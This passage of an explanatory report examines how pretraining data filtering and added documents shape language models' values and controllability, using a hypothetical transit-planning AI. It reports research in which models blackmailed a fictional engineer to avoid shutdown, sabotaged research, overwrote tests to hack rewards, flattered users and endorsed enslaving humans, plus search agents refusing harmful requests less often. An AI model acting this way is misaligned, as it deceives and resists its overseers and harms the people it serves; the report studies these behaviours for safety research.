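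How much this filtering affects Chinese models' answers is hard to tell, because the same companies also restrict answers through post-training. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found DeepSeek's answers more favourable to China on 99% of questions, in both English and Chinese. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine recent models in both languages. A model that had only absorbed state text would probably favour China most when answering in Chinese, so DeepSeek's strongly pro-China answers in English may reflect deliberate choices by the developer.

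### Rewriting the corpus

In June 2025, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, announced a more ambitious plan to use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained far too much garbage. He also asked users of his social network, X, for "divisive facts" to use in training, by which he meant things that were politically incorrect but true.

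When xAI released Grok 4 the next month, its announcement described a large increase in reinforcement learning and didn't mention a rewritten corpus. In October 2025, the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, though some articles were copied almost word for word from Wikipedia. Grokipedia could be part of such a corpus, but public information doesn't establish whether xAI has retrained a model on a rewritten corpus.

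The plan is technically plausible. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful web pages at scale, and their program would have worked just as well with other instructions. A developer could ask for an explanation of why lynching was wrong, or for a version of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square in which the army restored order. Dropping outlets, lowering weights and adding text can also be used to promote any political view. The *Nature* researchers made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government by adding articles, and a developer could presumably push a model the other way by adding articles by that government's critics.

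However, a company can influence a model's politics without retraining it. Waight and colleagues mention that in May 2025, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind Grok's responses had made it dwell on one political subject. Users noticed within a day, because Grok brought up violence against white South Africans in reply to questions about baseball. A slant learned from a rewritten corpus would probably be harder to notice, since the model would have no obvious instruction to repeat and might lack the facts that contradict the slant.

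### Disclosing the criteria

The *Nature* researchers call for more transparency about training data, and some governments have begun to require it. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, which is one reason Tilde described its filter in such detail. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to state whether they cleaned or modified their data and for what purpose.

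A short summary of a filter may not reveal much, because "We removed misinformation" could describe deleting 190 fake news sites or deleting everything a company's owner considers wrong. To judge a filter, outsiders would need the instructions given to the classifier, the list of blocked sources, a random sample of deleted documents, and the model's answers with and without the filter. Tilde published its criteria but lacked the resources for that last comparison, and most large companies publish far less.

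Full disclosure also helps the people whose text the filter is meant to stop. Bergmanis and colleagues describe Pravda, a pro-Russian network that published over 3.6 million articles across more than 190 websites in 2024, apparently to influence AI models more than human readers. Its operators could check a public blocklist and register new addresses the same day. A developer could give the list to independent auditors instead, but then the public would have to trust the auditors.

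Outsiders can check some of the results without seeing the corpus by asking a model the same political questions in many languages, as Waight and colleagues did. This test can reveal a slant, but not whether the slant came from a filter, from post-training or from a government that had censored the text years earlier. Publishing the criteria does not make them fair. China's rules state how many documents to inspect and what share must pass, which is more than most American companies reveal about their own filters. A Chinese developer can follow those rules openly and still remove the historian's account of the famine.

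## Does what a model reads shape what it values?

Training text can change some of a model's tendencies. Training on scripted news made Llama 2's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and training on 4chan posts made a small model more abusive. Someone building a planning AI would care more about other tendencies, such as whether it tells inspectors the truth or lets people switch it off.

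Researchers treat a language model's values as stable tendencies in its choices, and mostly avoid the question of whether it can value anything the way a person does. A model values honesty if it usually tells the truth when a lie would finish the task sooner, and keeps doing so when someone rewords the question, makes lying more advantageous or trains the model further on something else. A model's statements about its own values are weaker evidence, because it can learn to recite a policy without following it.

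### Training on text about AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that lie to people, seize power or kill their makers. Tice and colleagues asked whether a model trained on such text learns to behave the same way, an effect called self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and cost about $35,000 to train.

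The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents that mentioned terms like Skynet, OpenAI or large language models, or that combined a word such as "robot" with a word such as "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including some that had little to do with AI. One was a podcast transcript that advertised a free course on professional networking, then speculated that humans would always be at war with any equally intelligent species.

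The researchers trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus about 1% invented documents. Other language models wrote these documents to match 2,671 of the 4,174 test questions. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 news articles, textbook chapters, plot summaries and similar pieces in which an AI faces a similar situation and behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The other 1,503 questions, from a textbook on AI safety, had no matching documents, so that the researchers could check whether any effect carried over to them.

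The score is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action from the two offered. The researchers worded each prompt four ways and gave the options in both orders. Random guessing would score 50%. In the table, "added late" means that the model read the invented documents only during an extra billion tokens of training at the end, and read about a tenth as many of them.

| Text about AI | Matched questions | Textbook questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
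|---|---|---|---|
| Left as found | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Bad behaviour added late | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Good behaviour added late | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |
| Mostly removed, good behaviour added throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% |

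Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the score from 45% to 9%, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Post-training narrowed the gap between the two models from about 36 points to 22. When the researchers also told the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model without the added documents scored 34% and the model with them scored 9%.

A model that read the documents about misbehaving AI throughout training did slightly worse than the unfiltered model before post-training, but better afterwards (27% against 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a clearer idea of bad behaviour, which post-training could then suppress, as in the toxicity experiments. But a model that read such documents late in training was still worse than the unfiltered one after post-training, and the researchers have no clear explanation why. They trained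 each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The added documents cost a little general ability. Average scores on seven ordinary tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

On these figures, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Before post-training, filtering lowered the score by 14 points and adding documents lowered it by 36. After post-training, the reductions were 4 and 22 points. Filtering on top of the added documents helped a little before post-training but made no consistent difference afterwards.

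The comparison favours the added documents, though. The researchers wrote those documents to fit most of the test questions, whereas the filter was a crude word list that also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI. A filter that removed only stories of AI misconduct might have done better or worse, but the experiment didn't include one.

The unfiltered model's score is also hard to interpret because it is so close to 50%. Suppose a model guesses on a share g of the questions and picks the misaligned action on a share m of the rest. Its score is then

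g/2 + (1 − g)m.

A score of 45% could come from a model that never guesses and picks the misaligned action 45% of the time, or from one that guesses on 80% of the questions and picks the misaligned action on only 25% of the rest. The order of the options also affected the unfiltered model most, which suggests that it often had no firm preference. A model that guessed on more than 18% of the questions would score above 9% from its guesses alone, so a model that scores 9% must be guessing less often than that. The added documents therefore clearly gave the model a preference, but filtering may have changed the model's preferences less than the fall from 45% to 31% implies.

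The results of a personality test are another reason to be cautious about filtering. The filtered model had looked better than the unfiltered one on a different test, but on this one it scored higher for narcissism, psychopathy and willingness to manipulate others. Tice and colleagues think this is probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random.

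Many of the good examples also describe bad behaviour. In a typical document, an AI considers deceiving its developers, explains why it could, and decides against it. A filter that removed every discussion of AI deception would remove these documents too.

Ordinary training can produce similar results on these questions without the added documents. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which was not part of the experiment and had far more training, scored 15% after its own post-training, close to the 13% scored by the experiment's best model. GPT-5.2, a much more capable commercial model, scored below 1% when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The test is therefore too easy to distinguish between leading models.

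### Learning a character

The proposed explanation is that a model learns from descriptions what sort of character an AI assistant is. A text predictor can continue a speech by a nervous bank clerk or a cheerful pirate because it has read about both. A prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" introduces another character, and the model continues the text based on what it has learned about how such a character would act. Post-training then shapes that character through example conversations, but no set of examples covers every situation, and in the situations left out the model may fall back on what it read in pretraining.

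Anthropic's researchers came to a similar view after finding that Claude models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that their safety training had become tied to the Claude character, and that under another name the model behaved more like the AIs in science fiction. The unfamiliar name might also have made the scenario look more like a story, in which a dramatic betrayal is likely.

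Familiarity with the test could also explain Tice and colleagues' results. All the models had read about a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so knowing the format can't explain the differences between them. But the invented documents described situations close to those in the matched questions, including what the AI chose, so a model could do well by remembering the choice. The results on the textbook questions count against this, because no documents matched those questions. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, and the options often follow a pattern. In the examples that Tice and colleagues print, the aligned option often mentions a drawback, with a phrase such as "even though this might", while the misaligned one tends to include an excuse beginning with "since". A model could learn to prefer the option that involves a sacrifice without learning anything that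 would affect its behaviour elsewhere.

Another possibility is that documents about AI conduct mainly make the difference between good and bad conduct more noticeable to the model, and post-training then teaches the model to choose good conduct. This would explain why reading about misbehaving AI throughout training led to a better score after post-training, but not why reading the same kind of document late in training led to a worse one.

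If models learn a character from descriptions, as the character explanation holds, fiction should work well, but it did little in Tice's experiments. The researchers tried 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They suggest that too much of the text was about scenery and plot, or that a small model couldn't apply a lesson from such a story to a question about escaping from a laboratory's servers. Anthropic had more success with stories on a larger model, as described below.

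Invented documents don't always have the intended effect on a model. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to their training text, but this didn't improve on filtering alone, whether the errors were plausible or drastic. This result doesn't contradict Tice's, because a document about an honest AI only has to influence a model's choice between two actions.

### What developers have tried since

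Anthropic now uses invented documents to help train its commercial models. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs behaving admirably significantly reduced misconduct in their tests, although the stories weren't about blackmail or anything else the tests covered. A larger collection, which added documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning in their experiments.

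They also tested whether examples of good behaviour work better when they include explanations. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%. A company ran these tests on its own products, and outsiders can't repeat them without access to the same models. But it had a practical reason to find out which method worked, and it reports its disappointing results along with the good ones.

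Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explanations more directly by training models on documents that discuss a specification of how they should behave. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning examples. This fits the idea that earlier training affects how a model interprets later examples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines Tice's hypothesis using agents based on language models, with less encouraging results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the effects tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason, and saw no clear improvement on more realistic tests of conversation and tool use. In most of the settings, documents about misbehaving AI reportedly helped about as much as documents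 about well-behaved AI, which would fit the explanation that either kind makes the distinction between good and bad behavior more noticeable.

Baines and colleagues ran the most demanding public test of whether such values last. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that gives each run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. Others read about dispatchers who hire the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same crew, and tested them on cases where the rules led to different crews.

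The largest model had 110 billion parameters and read 190 million tokens of documents. It followed the charter in 90% of the test cases if the documents were about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew in 92% if they were about profit. The same fine-tuning had therefore produced opposite values, as in the work on specifications. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases where the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as much as before. It also became much less likely to follow the charter as the crew the charter favoured became more expensive.

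This result is a little less surprising than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of the examples fit both rules equally well, so every example where the rules differed favoured profit. Still, real post-training data contains plenty of accidental lessons like this. For example, a planning AI might read thousands of documents about candour and then see a few hundred conversations in which a vague answer earned a higher rating.

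The documents also did little to teach rules that the later examples left out. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on examples that used only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised the largest model's success rate on the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. When they trained a different model with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, the advantage from reading shrank from 34 points to 8. The researchers ran most versions only once, in an invented setting, and acknowledge that large companies may have better methods. Their results support the claim that reading affects values, but suggest that later training can easily reverse the effect.

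### Changes in conduct that a topic filter would miss

A developer who filters by topic assumes that text about bad conduct is what teaches bad conduct. Several experiments since 2025 count against this.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no mention of the security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the requests asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

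The effect also occurs with other kinds of bad advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. All four became broadly misaligned, and documents about well-behaved AI didn't consistently prevent this. The model that had read those documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that misalignment varies a lot between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. Earlier training may therefore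 affect how misalignment spreads even if it doesn't prevent it.

Traits can also spread through text that seems to have no content. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the lists. The second copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment spread the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect generally required both models to have started from the same parameters, so it probably depends on tiny patterns that affect only closely related models.

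This is a concern for filtering, because no reader could detect a preference for owls in a list of numbers, but the effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by leaving a model's own parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. They found that the trait spread only with add-ons of certain sizes, and not when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters. It also mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed from those used in fine-tuning. With matching instructions, a preference for wolves rose from 9% to 50%, but with no instructions it reached only 13%. Pretraining adjusts all of a model's parameters, so a developer filtering a corpus probably faces less risk from this effect than one who fine-tunes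 a model on another model's output. However, Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in commercial models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, examines how descriptions of reward hacking affect a model's behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests that are supposed to check a program. The researchers trained models on invented documents claiming either that Claude often does this or that it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. Models trained on the documents claiming that Claude often does it flattered users more and sometimes overwrote the tests in programming tasks. Further training similar to what commercial models receive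 removed the worst behaviour, but some subtler differences remained.

A later Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, known as reward hacking, and then misbehaved more widely. As *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises it, ordinary safety training made the models behave well in conversation but not when they worked as agents. Training on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad conduct prevented the wider misbehaviour, but a filter for text about cheating would have removed those documents.

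Training on good examples can also make a model's behaviour worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four models on aligned examples and found that misalignment rose on related tests, but mostly not on general ones. A developer who checked only general behaviour could miss the increase.

### From text about AI to text about people

None of this evidence directly answers the question about human-society data. Tice and colleagues set out to vary only text about AI. Their filter accidentally removed some writing about people, but it left in nearly everything about markets, marriages, trials and wars. Anthropic's added documents were also about AI, as were those in the dispatcher experiment, even though the charter is about fairness between crews.

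The toxicity and state-media experiments varied human-society data, but they didn't test whether the models had become less honest, more likely to seek resources or harder to switch off. Wettig and colleagues varied the amount of text on social life and other topics, but they measured only the models' abilities.

Fine-tuning gives some indirect evidence. In the emergent misalignment experiments, training models on bad advice about people's health and money changed how they behaved in general. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect with good advice. They fine-tuned Claude on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the AI gave careful advice. They then tested it in situations where the AI itself faced the dilemma. Three million tokens of this advice improved its behaviour as much as 85 million tokens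 of examples resembling the tests.

Training a model on what to say about people's problems can therefore affect how it handles its own. But in all these cases, the examples presented the advice as the assistant's own words. A pretraining corpus contains text from millions of people, most of it unrelated to AI, and nothing in particular connects the swindler in a memoir to the model trained on it.

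Pretraining on data about people might still affect a model's values by shaping how it understands documents about AI. A model that has never read about deception learns little from the sentence "The assistant does not deceive its overseers." *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks to vary how much "misaligned" data a small model saw in pretraining. On harder tasks, bad behaviour that the model learned later spread to new areas only if its pretraining data had included the misaligned version. If the same holds for language, removing accounts of human deceit could limit the spread of bad behaviour, but it might also limit the spread of good behaviour. The artificial tasks can't show which effect would be larger.

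A direct test would be to train matched models on corpora with the same text about AI but different amounts of text about fraud, bargaining and office politics, then measure how honestly each model deals with the people who check its work. Four models would cost about $140,000 at Tice's price of $35,000 each. Interpreting the results would be harder, since a model that had read nothing about fraud might avoid deceiving an inspector because it was honest, didn't know how to deceive, or didn't understand the question and guessed.

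## What if a filtered model can read the missing material while it works?

A developer who has filtered a planner's training corpus still has to decide what the finished planner may read. A bus planner trained last year doesn't know that a bridge closed this morning, so its owners will want to give it documents or let it search the web. Those documents and web pages may contain the material the developer filtered out.

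A language model uses supplied text as it uses any prompt. If an attached notice gives the peak fare as 830 pesos, "830" becomes a likely continuation of "The peak fare is", even if no training document mentioned the fare. To search the web, the model writes a query, and an ordinary program runs the search and pastes the pages it finds into the context. None of this changes the model's parameters, so the model can no longer use the fare once the notice leaves its context, unless software saves the fare and supplies it again.

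The text helps only if the model has the background to understand it. Suppose a planner reads that bus drivers are "working to rule", or protesting by doing only what their contracts require. If it doesn't know what a labour dispute is, it might conclude that the drivers are following procedure and expect the buses to run on time. It could look up the phrase, but the explanation would mention unions, grievances and overtime, and the planner would have to look those up too.

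### An open-book exam

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with an open-book biology exam. They took 1,000 scientific abstracts from the collection they had used to build the filter and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from them. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that anyone else would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the exam both closed-book, with only the question and the options, and open-book, with the abstract added to the prompt.

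The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when given the abstracts. Removing the subject from the training data had not stopped the filtered models from using information about it in the abstracts.

The exam tested whether a model could find a stated fact in one short passage, which is much easier than learning a subject from many papers and then carrying out a project. The filtered models also had plenty of relevant background, because the filter had removed only a narrow part of biology and left most other science in place. A model trained without any human-society data would lack the background for understanding strikes or divorce, so it might do much worse on an open-book exam about them. Reading the missing material therefore most easily undoes narrow filters, which are the kind developers can build today.

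Circuit breaking, the post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of unwanted content, did help. In this version, the researchers trained small add-ons at several points in the model. The add-ons learned to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text. On text about the unwanted subject, they learned to push that activity in directions perpendicular to the original ones, which scrambles the information it carries. This happens whenever the model processes such text, including in a prompt. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking were less likely to answer correctly, even when the abstract contained the answer.

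Filtering and circuit breaking compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking, but the filtered models resisted it for much longer. Attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text still succeeded against every defence the researchers tried.

Circuit breaking would cause difficulties for a planner that has to deal with people. If engineers used it to disrupt their transit planner's internal representations of inspectors, the planner might also fail to process an inspector's letter about a dangerous platform.

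O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could usually search without the model, so the tool may add little to the danger of misuse. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their models on their own servers, because these companies could filter a sensitive subject out of training and then attach a database on that subject only for users they trust. A transit agency could similarly give its planner a passenger survey for one task and withhold it for the next. Neither arrangement is possible with an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it decides what it reads.

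### Searching and refusing

Access to a search tool can also change how a model behaves. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and four open-weight models with three to seven billion parameters. Each model responded to harmful requests on its own, then as an agent that could search Wikipedia, then as an agent that could search the open web through one of two programs, Agno or AutoGen. The researchers also tested safety instructions that told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. The table shows the five models' average refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests.

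| Search access | Refused, set 1 | Refused, set 2 | Set 1, safety instructions | Set 2, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 84% | not tested | not tested |
| Wikipedia | 80% | 63% | 85% | 72% |
| Open web (Agno) | 78% | 61% | 86% | 70% |
| Open web (AutoGen) | 83% | 60% | 87% | 75% |

The models refused less often with search, and the safety instructions only partly offset this. The agents' answers also followed stereotypes more often on two tests of bias. But search made the models more accurate. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, one model's average score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5.

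Nearly all of the drop in these averages comes with Wikipedia access, although Yu and colleagues present it as a decline that gets worse as access widens. In a separate test with one model, a single retrieved document caused most of the change, and better search results did not restore the refusals. On 250 harmless requests, search made no significant difference to how safe the answers were. The researchers suggest that an agent told to search and summarise treats a request as a research task and is less likely to assess whether it should help at all, but they didn't test this directly.

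They also write that search agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than models that were altered to remove refusals and can't search. This was true of some models on the bias tests, but on harmful requests the altered models usually still refused least.

These models were small, and a rate from 2025 may not apply to today's best models. But *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a similar problem, that even pages warning against a harmful act made models more willing to help with it. A developer who checks that a planner refuses to mislead inspectors should therefore repeat the test with the planner's search tool switched on.

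### Why one test found 75% and another 70%

In 2026, three groups published tests of how chatbots with web search handle material from governments that spread propaganda. Their headline figures seem to contradict one another.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question, like "Did this happen?", and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They asked six popular chatbots the 30 questions in English. The chatbots rebutted the false stories about three-quarters of the time and failed outright less often than the first page of results from ordinary search engines.

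GDI, which compiles lists of disinformation sites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The models gave 128 answers each, and Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

The two figures measure different things. NPR counted a success when an answer began by correcting the claim, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. GDI counted every answer that repeated the claim, including answers that then contradicted it. For example, NPR counted a success when an answer from Google's Gemini attributed the monastery story to a Russian disinformation campaign, but GDI's method might have recorded the same answer as a repetition with a rebuttal. GDI also reported how the models treated the claims they repeated, which gives the following shares of all answers.

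| Type of answer | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it with a warning or rebuttal | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

Claude therefore left the claim unchallenged in about 28% of its answers and Mistral in about 57%. Claude's figure is close to the failure rate NPR found across six chatbots, which didn't include Mistral. Mistral's models also did poorly on an Estonian test of 60 models, while Claude models took the top places, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*

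But NPR's rule was stricter than this comparison suggests, because NPR counted a late or partial warning as a failure. One Meta AI answer, for example, falsely stated that a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally. The answer included a caution in its sixth paragraph, but NPR did not count it as a success. Many of Claude's answers with warnings in the GDI test would probably have failed under NPR's rule too.

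The choice of questions therefore explains much of the remaining gap. GDI deliberately asked about data voids, topics with little or no independent coverage. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It hadn't, but Russian state media said it had, and no mainstream outlet had written about the battle. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. That is a sensible answer, but it doesn't tell the user that the claim is false. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from saying there was no evidence of a capture to presenting the capture as fact.

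In contrast, NewsGuard had already written a fact-check for each of NPR's stories. The political scientist Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. GDI's figure is best read as a result for the hardest questions. *Anthropic's AI Chatbot Is Leaning More on Russian and Iranian Propaganda Sources* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods only 15% of the time when NewsGuard asked about them in the voice of typical users. All of those answers cited Russian state-affiliated media.

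The third test counted citations and didn't measure whether the answers were true. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. Every question ended with an instruction to cite sources. Media that FDD considers state-aligned appeared in 57% of the answers.

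Much of that figure comes from Al Jazeera, which the models cited 52% of the time. FDD classes it as state-aligned because the Qatari government provides most of its funding and members of the ruling family run it. Someone who gave more weight to its reporting would get a lower total. Pravda and TASS, the two Kremlin-aligned outlets that FDD highlights, appeared in citations for 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine. A citation may also be harmless, or even useful, if the answer explains who published the page and why. NPR found that chatbots linked to state media about as often as search engines did.

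FDD attributes the citations partly to the same imbalance that affects training corpora, since state outlets are open to AI companies' programs while many independent newspapers block them. It cites a survey in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from looking up their articles to answer questions, so the imbalance also limits which pages a finished model can consult.

### Limits on what a planner reads

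Many of a planner's questions fall into data voids. A brake part's price may appear only on the supplier's website, and a rural road closure only on the local council's. A supplier who wants to charge more can announce a false shortage, and probably nobody will publish a correction.

The simplest way to keep a planner from reading false or withheld material is to give it no web access. Staff can supply diesel prices, travel times and closed roads in a table, which contains little about how people think. But if they upload the table at midnight and a bridge closes at 7 a.m., the planner will send buses over that bridge for the next 17 hours. An automatic feed from the road authority would fix this, but it would reopen a connection to the outside. Rules are harder to put in a table. A regulation on drivers' rest periods refers to other laws and lists exceptions for emergencies, so someone has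 to give the planner the text or work out the implications for it. Any limit on what the planner can read also depends on containment, which failed in several tests of AI agents in 2026.

A developer can instead let the planner read only approved sources, such as the road authority, the official register of laws and a few suppliers. People can check a short list carefully, but the planner will miss a cheaper supplier who isn't on it, or a residents' page announcing a march along the number 14 route. Official sites also contain a lot of human-society data. A transit authority's website may include the minutes of public hearings, which record what angry parents said about school buses and may show which objections the board ignored. In Yu's experiment, limiting agents to one well-known source, Wikipedia, hardly protected their refusals.

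Excluding known bad sources still lets the planner find new suppliers and unexpected closures. GDI tried this by giving Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers; with it, they appeared for only one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that the list had no effect, but Claude could still have found the claim on other sites, and blocking sites doesn't add pages that refute it.

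Even legal bans don't reliably keep an outlet out of chatbots' answers. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports for Euronews that researchers found Gemini and other models citing an outlet under European Union sanctions. A planner may also have good reason to read a state outlet, since it can be the first to publish a new tariff or a border closure. An exclusion list doesn't serve the original aim of keeping a planner ignorant of people, because nearly every site it leaves open contains information about them.

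A program could keep each page but add provenance labels before the planner reads it, showing who published it, who owns the publisher, and whether an independent source confirms the claim. FDD recommends that AI companies label state-aligned sources this way and rank them lower when independent sources exist. With these labels, the planner could treat a ministry's report that a road is open as unconfirmed and ask a driver before sending a convoy.

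The developer can't leave the labelling to the model. When FDD's researchers asked Claude to pick out the state-aligned outlets from a list, it missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns. People have to maintain the labels, and they will disagree about outlets like Al Jazeera. Labels also stop working when a claim has been copied to a site with no obvious owner. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways and only one of them produced citations, so the links at the end of an answer don't show everything the model read. An auditor would also need the planner's search logs.

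Labels address false information but don't withhold anything. An inspectors' handbook with an accurate label still tells the planner which bolts the inspectors check.

A transit agency could set different limits for different kinds of information. Prices and closures could arrive as numbers in fixed fields, rules could come from the official register, and news could go to a staff member who decides what to pass on to the planner. The planner would then read very little about people but still get the price of diesel. But it would depend on the staff member to notice, for example, that the students who jumped the turnstiles on Monday plan to do it again on Friday, and the table may not have a field for reporting that.

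## Does knowing less make a capable system easier to control?

A planner that receives only prices, closures and rules will know little about people, but its owners still have to control it. Control includes preventing misuse, checking the system's output, giving it instructions it understands, correcting it and stopping it. Knowing little about human society makes some of these tasks easier and others harder.

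| Part of control | How ignorance of people can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | The system lacks knowledge that a criminal needs | It may not recognise a harmful request |
| Checking outputs | It can't aim its work at what inspectors miss | It can't tell inspectors what they are likely to miss |
| Giving instructions | Hardly at all | It can't fill in what the user left out |
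| Correcting | It is worse at arguing or pretending to comply | It may apply a correction too narrowly |
| Stopping | It is worse at talking staff out of it | It may not know what a stop order means |

A model's ignorance helps most against misuse that requires specialist knowledge, such as the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. Crimes against individuals often require much less. Suppose a user asks a transit-planning AI which passengers get off alone at the last stop after midnight. The user may be planning a shuttle service or looking for a victim. An AI that knows about stalking could refuse to release individual journeys, but one that doesn't would treat the request as an ordinary database query.

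A planner that doesn't know what inspectors overlook can't exploit it, as Kumar and Garrabrant argued, but it also can't direct their attention to what they might miss. An engineer who hands over a 600-page design will usually mention the three assumptions that worry her. A planner that doesn't know what its readers skip might give the width of a handrail as much space as the load on a bridge.

Ignorance does the most damage when people give instructions, because they leave out what they expect the listener to know, as the manager of the number 14 bus did. If she asks for the cheapest overnight parking for 60 buses in August, the planner might book a field beside a cemetery because it is flat, empty and close to the depot. It could ask her questions first, but a parking plan involves hundreds of choices, and the planner needs to know something about her to pick the few worth asking about.

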